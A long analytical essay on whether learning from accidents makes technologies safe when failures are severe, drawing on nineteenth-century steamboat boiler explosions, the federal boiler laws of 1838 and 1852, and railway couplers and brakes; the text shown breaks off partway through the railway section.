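# Does learning from deployment make a technology safe when failures are severe?

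## The argument for learning from deployment, and how accident rates are read

Learning from deployment means reducing a technology's failures by using it, observing what goes wrong and correcting it. Steam boilers, railways, coal mines and cars all kill people at far lower rates than they once did, in large part because engineers, operators and lawmakers learned from accidents. *What the first 100 years of the railways can teach us* (Parsons, Rivett and Anderson, 2023) presents the idea in its usual form. Britain's early railways had terrible accidents, including a collision in Clayton Tunnel in 1861 that killed 23 people, and the lessons led to better locomotives, safer ways of working and new laws. It is much less settled whether the same method makes a technology safe when a single failure can kill a great many people or could be final.

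Within days of the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Wildavsky (1979) made the case for learning from deployment in *Trial Without Error*. He was answering the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have survived such a test. He argued that first models are rarely reliable and bugs disappear as experience accumulates, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected, and that doing nothing has its own risks. He would still have guarded in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry. He kept roughly this balance in a later book, *Searching for Safety*, arguing that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm but that learning from error is usually better.

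Two other political scientists, Morone and Woodhouse (1988), argue in *Averting Catastrophe* that trial and error works well when the effects of errors are "bearably mild" and intelligible news of them arrives fairly promptly. Some technologies meet neither condition. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate, and a polluted aquifer may need centuries to recover. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes a tension between knowing a technology's risks and still having the legal, political and managerial means to act on them. People learn about the risks by using the technology, but by then a good deal may depend on it.

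Both camps accept that people learn from accidents. They disagree about how much damage occurs while people learn, and about whether the learning comes before some irreversible harm.

### Learning from use and testing before release

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing a technology in successive versions so that each release informs the next. The AI developer OpenAI uses the phrase for its own releases. Learning from deployment can also happen without such a policy. The builders of the first steamboats learned from them, although nobody had planned the boats as a series of trials. Testing before release differs from both because the tester looks for faults under controlled conditions, before the technology can hurt its users or the public.

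Testing before deployment can miss most of a machine's problems. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, traced every diagnosed problem serious enough to need repair in two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One machine inspected dots of solder paste on circuit boards and the other placed components on them. Of the 27 problems, 22 were discovered only after the machines went into use. For instance, the placing machine's camera worked perfectly on green boards in the laboratory but sometimes failed in the factory, where some boards were light yellow. The factory staff had always known about the yellow boards, but the developers had not thought to ask.

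In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed while the engineers were designing the machine, and in 10 of those the designers had it in their own laboratory. No test before release could have caught the other seven, because they resulted from changes people made afterwards. For example, engineers working on something else thinned the plastic film on the boards, and the inspection machine's laser began to pass through it and measure the wrong surface.

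Von Hippel and Tyre doubt that better testing would have caught two thirds of the surprises, because a circuit board has color, weight, flexibility and many other properties, and which of them matters depends on the design chosen. The sample is small and comes from one company, and the harm in each case was a machine that stopped or worked badly. The study is good evidence that use exposes faults that designers miss, but it has no bearing on whether exposing them this way is justified when failures kill people.

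### The six premises

A severe failure, as the term is used here, is one that kills many people or does comparable harm, whether or not society can recover from it. The leak from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, which killed several thousand people in 1984, was severe. It still left governments and chemical companies able to change how such plants work. An irrecoverable failure is one after which there is no further chance to correct the technology or undo the harm to society. (Every death is irrecoverable for the person who dies; the term concerns the society that has to do the learning.)

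The argument that people learn from accidents, so continued use of a technology will make severe failures rare enough, needs something like the following premises.

1. *Correction.* Makers and operators fix the faults that use exposes.
2. *Motive.* Those able to fix a fault have reason to.
3. *Retention.* Lessons last, and they spread faster than new danger grows.
4. *Attribution.* People look for the cause in the right place.
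5. *Recovery.* No single failure ends the chance to correct.
6. *Transfer.* Lessons from common failures and present versions apply to severe failures and later versions.

The argument's conclusion is that continued use brings severe failures down to an acceptable rate, with an acceptable total amount of harm along the way. The total harm matters as well as the final rate, because a technology could become very safe only after causing more harm than anyone would have agreed to at the start, and the people harmed are often not those who benefit from the safety.

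In Morone and Woodhouse's account of the early history of pesticides, the premises held in some cases and failed in others. Farmers began to use inorganic sprays in the 1870s, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists checked the complaint by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying it as usual, and a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. Orchardists quickly complied, because their crops depended on the bees.

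The harm from arsenic on the fruit itself fell on strangers, so growers had less reason to prevent it. In 1919 Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears from the western states, some with more than twenty times the residue considered acceptable in world trade. The Department of Agriculture spent about a decade trying to educate growers, with little effect. Then, in the winter of 1925–26, British newspapers ran nearly a thousand pieces attacking American fruit, the British government threatened an embargo, and shippers took steps to limit the arsenic on exports. Fruit sold to Americans improved too, but a strong farm lobby kept its residues above what Britain allowed. The chemistry and the remedy were the same for both markets, so the difference in residues came from the difference in motive.

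Attribution went wrong in the same years. Newspapers wrongly blamed spray residues for an epidemic in southern New Jersey and Philadelphia, though federal inspectors who investigated did find apples with very high residues. Retained knowledge also lagged behind the danger. By the late 1980s, American industry had more than sixty thousand chemicals in commercial use, and toxicologists had adequately tested only about two thousand of them for causing cancer. Transfer looks weaker still, because seeing a spray immediately kill bees under a net is little help in judging a compound like DDT, whose effects took decades to establish.

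Morone and Woodhouse nonetheless concluded that trial and error had worked better for pesticides than they had expected, although long delays slowed the learning. Other technologies will probably show similarly mixed results. Steamboat boilers are a good case for testing correction, railway couplers and brakes for testing motive, coal mines for testing retention, and automobiles for testing attribution. Recovery is harder to test on any past technology, for reasons given below.

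### Exposure and the accident rate

A death count alone can't show whether a technology is getting safer, because it also depends on how much the technology is used. The accident rate accounts for this by dividing the number of accidents or deaths by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could occur, measured in units such as person-miles, worker-years or vehicle-miles.

Suppose passengers travel 10 million miles on a ferry company's boats in its first year and 20 of them die, a rate of 2 deaths per million passenger-miles. Ten years later the rate has fallen to 1, but passengers now travel 40 million miles a year, so 40 die. A defender of the company can correctly say that the risk per mile has halved, and a critic can correctly say that annual deaths have doubled.

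The same arithmetic applies year by year. Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, point out that deaths keep rising as long as traffic grows by a larger percentage than the rate falls. If traffic grows by 6 percent a year and the rate falls by 5 percent, deaths rise by about 0.7 percent a year for as long as both trends continue. But growth in use usually slows eventually. Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, showed that if traffic levels off while the rate keeps falling steadily, yearly deaths must rise to a single peak and then decline.

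Real figures can be more extreme than the ferry's. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated exposure and deaths from boiler explosions on steamboats on the American western rivers. In the table below, the number of deaths is the product of the two columns before it.

| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths |
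|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.596 | 30 |
| 1829 | 125 | 0.080 | 10 |
| 1830 | 102 | 1.151 | 117 |
| 1851 | 1,792 | 0.084 | 150 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.040 | 111 |

Between 1825 and 1860 exposure grew about 55-fold and the rate fell about 15-fold, so deaths nearly quadrupled.

The choice of period can reverse the conclusion. The rate fell by 93 percent from 1830 to 1851, but rose slightly from 1829 to 1851. Rates for severe accidents are especially sensitive to this choice because a single accident can dominate a year's figure. One explosion in 1830 killed about 60 people. Langlois and colleagues also give exactly the same passenger and crew mileage for 1830 as for 1828, although the fleet's tonnage had grown by more than a quarter. This looks like a copying error. If so, the true rate for 1830 was lower, though probably still the highest in the series.

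Manufacturing shows the same problem as steamboats. According to Aldrich's history of American workplace safety, manufacturing injuries fell from 24.2 per million hours worked in 1926 to 12.0 in 1960, which looks like steady learning, but the rate was 14.9 in 1939 and 15.2 in 1970. Part of the reason is that factories hire many new workers during booms, and new workers get hurt more often. It is safest to look at the whole series and distrust any claim that rests on two chosen years.

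Whether an accident rate rises or falls can also depend on its denominator. In *The Risk Game*, Slovic gives the example of coal mines between 1950 and 1970, where accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a great deal while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. The two rates moved in opposite directions because each miner was producing much more coal. Slovic remarks that a government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer the figure per ton, and a labor leader the figure per worker. Neither is obviously the right measure of whether people learned to make mining safer, since a machine that lets one miner do the work of three does save lives per ton, even if his own day is as dangerous as before.

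Accident rates can also fall because people move to safer work. Aldrich attributes part of the long improvement in American work safety to jobs moving from farming, mining and manufacturing to shops and offices, and part of the improvement in coal mining to the shift from underground to strip mining. These changes made the average worker safer even where the old jobs remained just as dangerous.

### Experience, mandates and catastrophes

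If the accident rate really did fall, advocates of learning from deployment credit experience, meaning that people found faults in ordinary use and fixed them. A mandate, a legal requirement to adopt a device, test or practice, can also lower the rate. So can the reaction to a catastrophe, when fear and publicity make owners spend money they had refused to spend before.

These are hard to separate, mainly because they arrive together. Legislatures tend to act after disasters, so a new law and public alarm often come in the same year. Langlois and colleagues describe the early federal debates over boilers as a series of reactions to spectacular explosions. But companies often adopt safety equipment before the law requires it. Aldrich recounts that American railroads began to fit automatic couplers and improved air brakes after 1888, and Congress required them in 1893. Comparing the years before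 and after 1893 would credit the law with some of what the companies had already begun. It could also understate the law's effect, if the companies moved early because they expected a law.

Chance can also distort accident rates. In late 1955 Connecticut's rate of road deaths reached its highest level of the decade, and on December 23 Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that convicted speeders would lose their licenses. Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* uses this case to analyze deaths before and after the crackdown as a series. Comparing only two years can mislead because an exceptionally bad year is usually partly bad luck, and a more ordinary one tends to follow whatever the governor does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It tends to make any rule that a government adopts because of a terrible year look effective,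 even if the rule does nothing.

One test is to fit the trend before a change and see whether it predicts what came after. Brüde and Elvik did this for six countries where road deaths peaked between 1966 and 1972. Earlier researchers had argued that slowing traffic growth and a steadily falling death rate were enough alone to produce the peak. If so, trends fitted only to the years before the peak should have predicted it. For Britain and the United States, they predicted no peak. In four countries the death rate fell faster after the peak than before it. The yearly decline went from 2.8 to 5.2 percent in Norway and from 1.9 to 3.3 percent in the United States. In Sweden it slowed from 6.7 to 5.0 percent, and in Denmark it hardly changed.

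Brüde and Elvik think new safety policies probably made a major contribution, but call measuring the exact share "difficult, if not impossible". That seems right, because the break in the trend is evidence that something changed around 1970, but several things did, and the break doesn't show how much each contributed. The steady decline before the break didn't come from experience alone either, since governments had been passing traffic laws all along.

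If steamboat owners fixed a known fault only after a disaster had frightened Congress into passing a law, then the disaster was part of the learning process, and any count of that process's harm should include the people killed. A society can learn this way only from disasters it can recover from, such as steamboat explosions.

### The technologies that remain to be studied

Long accident records exist only for technologies that people kept using, in societies that survived them. This selection bias makes the argument for learning from deployment look stronger than it is.

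Some technologies drop out of the sample historians study because people abandon them. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it developed severe nervous disorders. The agency withdrew its approval after the press reported the story, and the plant stopped production. One can call this learning from deployment, but people learned to stop making the pesticide, not how to make it safer. A historian looking for technologies with decades of falling accident rates would therefore not include leptophos.

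Irrecoverable failures would be missing from the record even more completely. Suppose the settlers on ten remote islands all adopt a new kind of stove. On three islands, an early fire destroys the settlement. On the other seven, people improve the stoves, and fires become rarer every year. A visitor who collects records from the inhabited islands will find that fires declined on each one, and may well conclude that people make a dangerous stove safe by using it.

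Morone and Woodhouse began by asking why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They found sensible precautions at work, but acknowledged that the country might "simply have been lucky", or that some of the harm had yet to appear. Their five cases cannot show how much of the good record was luck, because all came from a country where the worst had not happened. The histories of boilers, couplers, mines and cars have the same limitation. They can be strong evidence about correction, motive, retention and attribution, where failures leave traces in the record, but they are very weak evidence about recovery, because a technology whose failures had been unrecoverable would not be among them.

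## Correction through use: steamboat boilers, 1825–1860

Steamboats opened the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers, to two-way trade. Their boilers also exploded, killing passengers and crew by the dozen. The federal government did almost nothing effective about the explosions until 1852. If makers and operators fix the faults that use exposes, boilers on the western rivers should have become safer in the decades before then.

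### How boilers failed, and what craftsmen changed

A typical western boiler was a cylinder of quarter-inch wrought iron, about 32 feet long and 42 inches across, closed at each end by a cast-iron plate called a head. Hot gases from the fire passed through two large tubes, called flues, that ran through the water inside. The water kept the flues cool enough to hold their strength. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts the usual depth of water above the flues at only one inch, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive.

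The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main engine, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at landings because raising steam again would have taken time. The water kept boiling away without being replaced, and once its level fell below the flues, the bare iron overheated and softened. The steam then crushed the flue or tore the boiler open. Langlois and colleagues report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks, which is consistent with this sequence. Docks were also crowded. When the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighboring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

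Boilers could also burst with plenty of water in them. Some builders used bad iron, cracks started at the rivet holes, and owners ran patched second-hand boilers. Some plates were so thin that people could see them swell and shrink as the engine's valves opened and closed. The people learning to make boilers safer also made them more dangerous by raising the working pressure, because boats needed power against the current. It rose from between 50 and 125 pounds per square inch in the early engines to more than 200 in some by the mid-1850s.

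Most of the improvements were small and had no famous inventor. The historian Louis Hunter, whom Langlois and colleagues quote, gives the example of a boiler redesigned so that a crew could clean it in three hours instead of six. A few changes that spread around 1850 were directly relevant to explosions. The "doctor" pump, which ran separately from the paddle wheels, could feed the boilers while the boat stood at a landing. Boilermakers learned to shape the heads from wrought iron, which is less brittle than cast iron. Makers also developed an alkali-free glass that steam did not cloud, so engineers could read the water level directly through a glass tube. They had been judging it by opening small taps at different heights and seeing whether water or steam came out.

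All this supports the premise that use leads to correction, though the correction took a long time. In *Administration and "The Democracy"*, Mashaw (2008) reports that a House committee proposed a bill in 1832 requiring engineers to keep the pump running while a boat was stopped, but it did not pass. Anyone who read the committee's report would therefore have known of the danger at landings some twenty years before the doctor pump was common.

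### The Franklin Institute's experiments

River engineers knew that boilers tended to explode when their water was low, but not why. An explosion usually wrecked the boiler and often killed the person who had been watching it, so ordinary experience was a poor way to find the cause, and several wrong theories persisted for years.

On February 24, 1830, the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He offered money to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for promoting the mechanical arts, which had just begun its own inquiry. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, drew up a list of experiments costing about $1,500. The work ran from 1831 to 1836. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the equipment, which included an iron boiler three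 feet long and a smaller one made of glass, with brass ends, so that the experimenters could see the water. They blew up other boilers in an abandoned quarry.

The experimenters disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. When they injected water into hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they added. This contradicted another theory, that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. In the quarry, a slow, steady rise in pressure produced explosions just as violent as those from a sudden jump, which Western boatmen had believed was the only thing that could burst a boiler. This result probably mattered most in practice, because it meant that ordinary pressure could burst an ordinary boiler if the plate was too weak. A second group, under the chemist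 Walter Johnson, measured how heat changed the strength of iron and copper.

The findings spread very slowly on the rivers. Outside the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the Institute's, and Langlois and colleagues treat that year as the turning point in popular understanding. Even then many engineers weren't interested. According to a captain who admired the author of a pamphlet about explosions, a boy came aboard the *Knoxville* selling it on the day the boat exploded, and the engineer told him that he understood his business and had no use for such books. As late as December 1860, Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860* repeated the explanation that a boat at Chicago had exploded because its crew pumped water into an overheated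 boiler, which is close to the theory the Institute had rejected 24 years earlier.

Learning from deployment therefore deserves only part of the credit for safer steamboat boilers. Accidents gave people a reason to investigate, and craftsmen found useful remedies by trial and error. But the causes became clear only when experimenters deliberately burst boilers fitted with instruments, while keeping people at a distance.

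### The laws of 1838 and 1852

Bache's 1836 report to Congress included a draft law of twenty sections, which according to Mashaw contained all the technical provisions that Congress enacted in 1852. Congress did nothing with the draft at first. Then, on April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the *Moselle*, a boat famous for its speed, exploded just outside Cincinnati. White (2019), in *Blood and Steam*, puts the dead at 81, and Langlois and colleagues put them at 151. *Invention & Technology* reports more than 300 aboard and 117 survivors, which implies more than 180 deaths. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that summer. White argues that fear of sudden, random death produced the law, and that Americans had not changed their minds about regulation in general.

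The 1838 Act required boiler inspections every six months, but the inspector only had to certify that the boilers were fit for use. Congress left out the pressure test and nearly everything else that the Institute had recommended. A federal judge appointed inspectors at the owner's request. Their only pay for the job was the owner's fee of five dollars per boiler, so an inspector who failed boilers would soon have had no customers. Because boats traveled long distances, an owner could also look for the most lenient inspector on the route. By 1848 Edmund Burke's informants were describing the system as little more than a useless tax.

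Some of the Act's more specific rules may have done harm. Congress had ordered boats to connect their rudders with iron rods or chains, which would not burn through as rope did. The rods made the boats so hard to steer that Congress dropped the rule in 1843. It had also ordered crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped, and Burke reported that opening the valve by hand could set off an explosion in some circumstances.

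The 1852 Act, which took effect on January 1, 1853, was far stronger. Inspectors received a fixed annual salary, and the owners' fees went to the Treasury. Each year, inspectors had to test every passenger boat's boilers by filling them with water and pumping it to one and a half times the working pressure (the Institute had recommended three times). Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits during the test without exploding. The Act also required a reliable supply of feed water, iron plates stamped with their quality, and a second safety valve in a locked case to prevent the crew from tampering with it. Engineers and pilots needed a license, which the inspectors could revoke.

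The Act exempted ferries, tugs and freight boats, and its enforcement had limits. Langlois and colleagues give the Act's maximum pressure as 110 pounds per square inch. Bernhardt gives it as 150 but adds that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold boats to 170. In 1860 the *H. R. W. Hill* was carrying 120 pounds when a boiler head gave way and 45 people died. The head reportedly showed signs of an old crack.

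Before 1852, each engineer learned mainly from his own boats and from gossip. Much of the 1852 Act set up ways to learn from all boats, and it gave officials that job. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year, collected accident reports from every district and wrote new rules. Licensed engineers had to report defects or risk losing their licenses. In March 1853 the inspectors at Cincinnati investigated a collision in fog and found that the pilots had not sounded their bells and whistles every two minutes, as a new rule required. They suspended the pilots' licenses briefly and warned that they would treat later offenders more harshly.

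### Did the rate fall before the law worked?

In his 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power*, the historian John Burke described an unregulated system that failed until the public and scientifically informed people persuaded Congress to step in. Langlois and colleagues, who wrote their paper to test this account, agree that many people died but argue that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the start.

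Their yearly tables allow a comparison over longer periods. Each count in the table below comes from multiplying their yearly rates by the person-miles traveled, and covers only boiler explosions on the western rivers.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 3.8 | 0.20 | 5 |
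| 1830–37 | 59 | 570 | 2.4 | 0.23 | 10 |
| 1838–42 | 44 | 537 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 12 |
| 1843–47 | 52 | 403 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 8 |
| 1848–52 | 69 | 899 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 13 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 12 |

Both accounts are partly right. Deaths rose from about 90 in 1825–29 to about 900 in 1848–52, the disaster Burke described. But traffic grew about nineteen-fold over the same period, so the death rate fell from about 0.20 to 0.11 per million person-miles.

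Explosions per person-mile fell by almost four fifths, or about 6.5 percent a year, much more than deaths did. This is the best evidence for correction in the record, since engineers became much better at preventing explosions while boiler pressures were rising and before any effective law. But each explosion killed more than twice as many people as before, mainly because boats had become larger and more crowded.

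After 1852, the rate dropped sharply. To estimate how much of the drop came from the law, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the logarithm of each year's rate. It included a steady trend over time, the average age of the fleet, the number of people per boat and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 in 1853. That last variable had a coefficient of −1.049 for explosions, which means the rate was about 65 percent lower than the trend and the other variables predict (*e*^−1.049 ≈ 0.35). For deaths, the coefficient was −1.755, a fall of about 83 percent. A similar variable for the 1838 Act never showed a significant effect.

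These estimates are rough. The standard errors implied by the paper's figures give 95 percent ranges of about 34 to 81 percent for explosions and 42 to 95 percent for deaths.

Langlois and colleagues also extended the earlier trend past 1852 to estimate what would have happened without the law. Their projected rates imply about 131 explosions in 1853–60, compared with the 47 that occurred. The actual rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 and 42 percent below it by 1860. On this reading, the law brought several years' worth of improvement at once, and the old trend was slowly catching up. The projection assumes that craftsmen would have kept finding improvements at the same pace, which nobody can check.

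### How far to trust the numbers

The paper is an unpublished first draft from 1994, and it contains mistakes. One is the mileage for 1830, which appears to have been copied, though the error may be confined to the mileage table. Multiplying the printed rates by the mileages gives whole numbers of explosions and deaths for every other year, but 10.2 explosions and 116.8 deaths for 1830. A mileage of about 149 million, close to what the fleet's growth suggests, would give almost exactly 15 explosions and 171 deaths, while about 99 million would give 10 and 114.

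Another mistake is in a Chow test, which checks whether one equation can describe the years before and after a change. The printed statistic is 5.31, but the paper's own inputs give about 3.9. That still exceeds the critical value of 2.71, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. However, the test has to estimate four quantities from only nine years of data after the change.

Mashaw points out that the death counts from before the 1852 Act came from newspapers, which almost certainly exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as inspectors did. Langlois and colleagues used a series corrected against shipping directories, which should help. Even if the earlier counts were double the true number, the death rate would still have fallen by almost half after 1852.

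Timing is a harder problem because the doctor pump, wrought-iron heads and glass gauges all spread in the years just before the Act, and Edmund Burke's report came out in 1849. Their benefits could easily have appeared after 1852 and been mistaken for the law's. Langlois and colleagues tested this by changing the law's start date in their analysis. Starting it in 1848 or 1850 gave no significant effect, and starting it in 1854 or 1856 gave a weaker one than the true date. Regression to the mean is also a concern, since 1850 and 1852 were unusually deadly, with about 250 deaths each. But bad luck before the Act cannot explain why the explosion rate was lower in each of the eight years from 1853 to 1860 than in any earlier year.

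The 1852 Act probably prevented many explosions, partly by forcing careless owners to adopt what careful ones already had. In August 1853, an engineer who had campaigned for the law claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since January. The supervising inspectors more cautiously reported that explosions had dropped to a fifth of their earlier rate, and declined to say how much of this came from the law and how much from luck.

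Historians have not settled the matter either. Bernhardt cites David Denault's 1993 dissertation as showing that no one can prove the inspection service lowered the death rate, and that better knowledge of materials did more. But Denault also co-wrote the 1994 paper, which found a large effect from the Act. That paper also suggests that federally funded research may have mattered more than regulation, but its equations include no measure of research, so they can't support the comparison.

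The figures also leave out steamboat deaths from all other causes, including snags (sunken trees that tore open hulls), fires and collisions. Scientific American counted 487 steamboat deaths nationwide in 1860. Explosions caused 138 of them and collisions 308, including 300 from the sinking of the *Lady Elgin* on Lake Michigan. A falling explosion rate is therefore much weaker evidence about the safety of steamboats as a whole than about the safety of their boilers.

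Correction worked on the western rivers, but many people died after the remedy was known. This delay is the main argument here against learning from deployment. The Institute had told Congress what to do in 1836, and explosions on these rivers killed about 1,840 people between 1838 and 1852. If the 1852 rules had applied from 1838 and had prevented roughly a third of the explosions, the low end of their estimated effect, they would have saved about 600 lives.

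### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 Act also led to a mandate that went wrong. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, had designed a "safety guard" to warn of an overheated boiler. A metal tube reached down to the flue and held a spindle set in a small amount of solid alloy, which melted at a chosen temperature. If the flue grew too hot, the alloy melted, a weight turned the spindle, and the device sounded an alarm.

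The tube came from the Franklin Institute's research. French law had required plugs of such alloys in boilers, but the Institute found that steam pressure squeezed some of the metals out of the mixture and changed its melting point. Bache therefore enclosed the alloy. The Act called for alloyed metals without naming Evans, whose patented guard was the obvious way to use them. The Treasury promoted the guard hard, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried one.

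The alloys did not melt sharply, and James Booth, a chemist at the US Mint, spent most of 1854 trying to make reliable ones. A mixture of seven parts tin to four parts lead worked fairly well, but only at lower temperatures. The alloys meant for higher pressures softened gradually, over a range of as much as 65 degrees Fahrenheit, equivalent to a difference of about 100 pounds per square inch in steam pressure. Booth called such an alloy "absolutely valueless". His table of melting points, completed in early 1855, stopped at 110 pounds, and many western boats ran well above that.

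Engineers complained that the guards went off when nothing was wrong. They called them humbug and nuisances, and resented paying for a patented device they suspected was badly made. They also disliked the guards because they were used to disabling safety valves when they wanted more power, and a working guard would have stopped them. Government officials could therefore dismiss good evidence of a faulty device as the grumbling of men who didn't want supervision.

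In May 1854 the supervising inspector at Cincinnati asked the Treasury to have the words "alloyed metals" removed from the law so that his district could use other devices, but he received no answer. Open resistance broke out in 1859, and by the early 1860s the inspectors had quietly abandoned the alloy guard. Users had exposed the fault within about a year of the Act taking effect. Undoing the legal requirement took several more years, whereas a craftsman who had chosen the wrong pump could have bought another.

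### Boilers on land

Factories, mills and hotels also used boilers, but the steamboat laws did not cover them. Some owners of land engines asked the steamboat inspectors for inspections anyway. After 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sold inspections and insured boilers that its inspectors had approved. The company's records show 365 boiler explosions in the United States in 1897. The number of boilers had grown enormously, so this count does not measure the rate of explosions, but explosions were still common almost half a century after Congress had acted on steamboat boilers.

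In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. Within a few years Massachusetts introduced detailed rules for building boilers. Other states began to write their own, but the rules differed, and manufacturers faced having to build a different boiler for each state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) drew up a single code, first issued in 1915, that states and cities could adopt as law.

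## Who has reason to fix a known danger: railway couplers and brakes

A steamboat boiler explosion usually destroyed the owner's boat, but a railroad worker could lose a hand coupling two freight cars without any damage to the cars or delay to the train. Many railroad companies therefore lacked a strong motive to prevent these accidents, even though railroad people knew exactly how they happened and, by the late 1880s, had equipment that would prevent most of them.

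### Coupling and braking by hand

For most of the nineteenth century, an iron link and two pins joined each pair of American freight cars. According to *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, a 1920s study by the International Labour Office, a man stood between two cars as they rolled together and guided the link into its socket with one hand. He had to snatch that hand away before the cars met, while dropping the pin into place with the other. Railroad workers called the device the "man killer". McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) reports that people often judged a trainman's experience by how many fingers he was missing.

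Stopping a freight train was even deadlier. Each car had its own hand brake, worked from the roof, so brakemen had to go from car to car along the top of a moving train. Some fell, and others hit low bridges. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died.

Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. ASME's *Janney Coupler* compares its shape to a curved human hand. When two cars bump together, their couplers close around each other and lock, and a worker can release them with a lever at the side of the car. George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. In the later, automatic version, compressed air in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off. The brakes go on in every car when the engineer lets air out or the train breaks in two. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* reports that by 1880 American railroads had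 put the automatic brake on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars. But freight trains were too long for it to work well until Westinghouse modified it in about 1887. Aldrich dates a practical remedy from that change. Railroads began fitting both devices to freight cars after 1888.

### Why the railroads were slow

Charles Francis Adams, who had spent ten years as a railroad commissioner in Massachusetts, noticed that some deaths led to reform and others didn't. His *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879) says that people waste human life freely as long as the manner of death is customary and not too visible. Freight brakemen died one at a time, and their deaths didn't make the front page. After each passenger disaster, however, the public and the courts held the company responsible, and inventors looked for a remedy. In December 1867, for instance, the last car of an express derailed near Angola,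 New York. The crew could not stop the train in the 1,200 feet before a bridge, and about forty people died when the car fell and caught fire. Adams blamed the disaster mainly on the lack of good brakes.

A worker's death also cost a railroad little, perhaps $200. An injured worker or his heirs could sue, but courts usually rejected the claim if the railroad could show that the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that he was partly at fault. Surveys from about 1900, which Aldrich cites, found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything. The average payment was about half a year's pay.

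Coupling accidents killed 433 railroad employees in 1893. At $200 each, payments for these deaths would come to about $87,000, or roughly nine cents a year for each of the 986,000 or so locomotives and cars that still lacked automatic couplers. Payments for injuries would add to this, and Aldrich allows that railroads may have had to pay higher wages for dangerous jobs. Even so, a manager who considered only what accidents cost his company had very little reason to buy new couplers.

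A railroad did have a commercial reason to install automatic couplers and air brakes, because they saved time and made longer, heavier trains possible. McChord (1913), a member of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated the railroads, described these savings as abundant in *Prevention of Railroad Accidents*. But most of the savings came only after other companies had converted too, because freight cars traveled across the country on different companies' lines.

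If a fraction *p* of all cars have automatic couplers and cars meet at random, both cars will have one in only *p*² of couplings. In 1893, when a quarter of vehicles had them, that would have been about 6 percent. Cars do not meet at random, and a railroad that kept its cars on its own lines would have done better. Still, the first company to convert paid the full cost and waited years for most of the benefit.

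A half-converted fleet could also be more dangerous than an unconverted one. Several states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, and McChord thought they made matters worse, because railroads adopted different types of coupler in different states. These often didn't fit each other, so a man still had to go between the cars to join them. The Master Car Builders, a professional association, had settled on one interchangeable type by about 1888 but could not make anyone buy it.

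### What the statistics and the law added

The ICC published its first accident statistics in 1889–90. Earlier counts had concentrated on wrecks. McDonald reprints a table of 460 employee deaths for 1892, sorted by causes such as defective track, obstructions and negligence, with no line for coupling or for falls from car roofs. The ICC's figures imply that about 2,700 railroad employees died at work in 1893. The two counts evidently covered different kinds of accident, but anyone relying on McDonald's table would have missed most of the deaths. Trainmen already knew that coupling was dangerous, but Congress needed statistics to see it. The ICC's secretary, Edward Moseley, began campaigning for a federal law in 1889.

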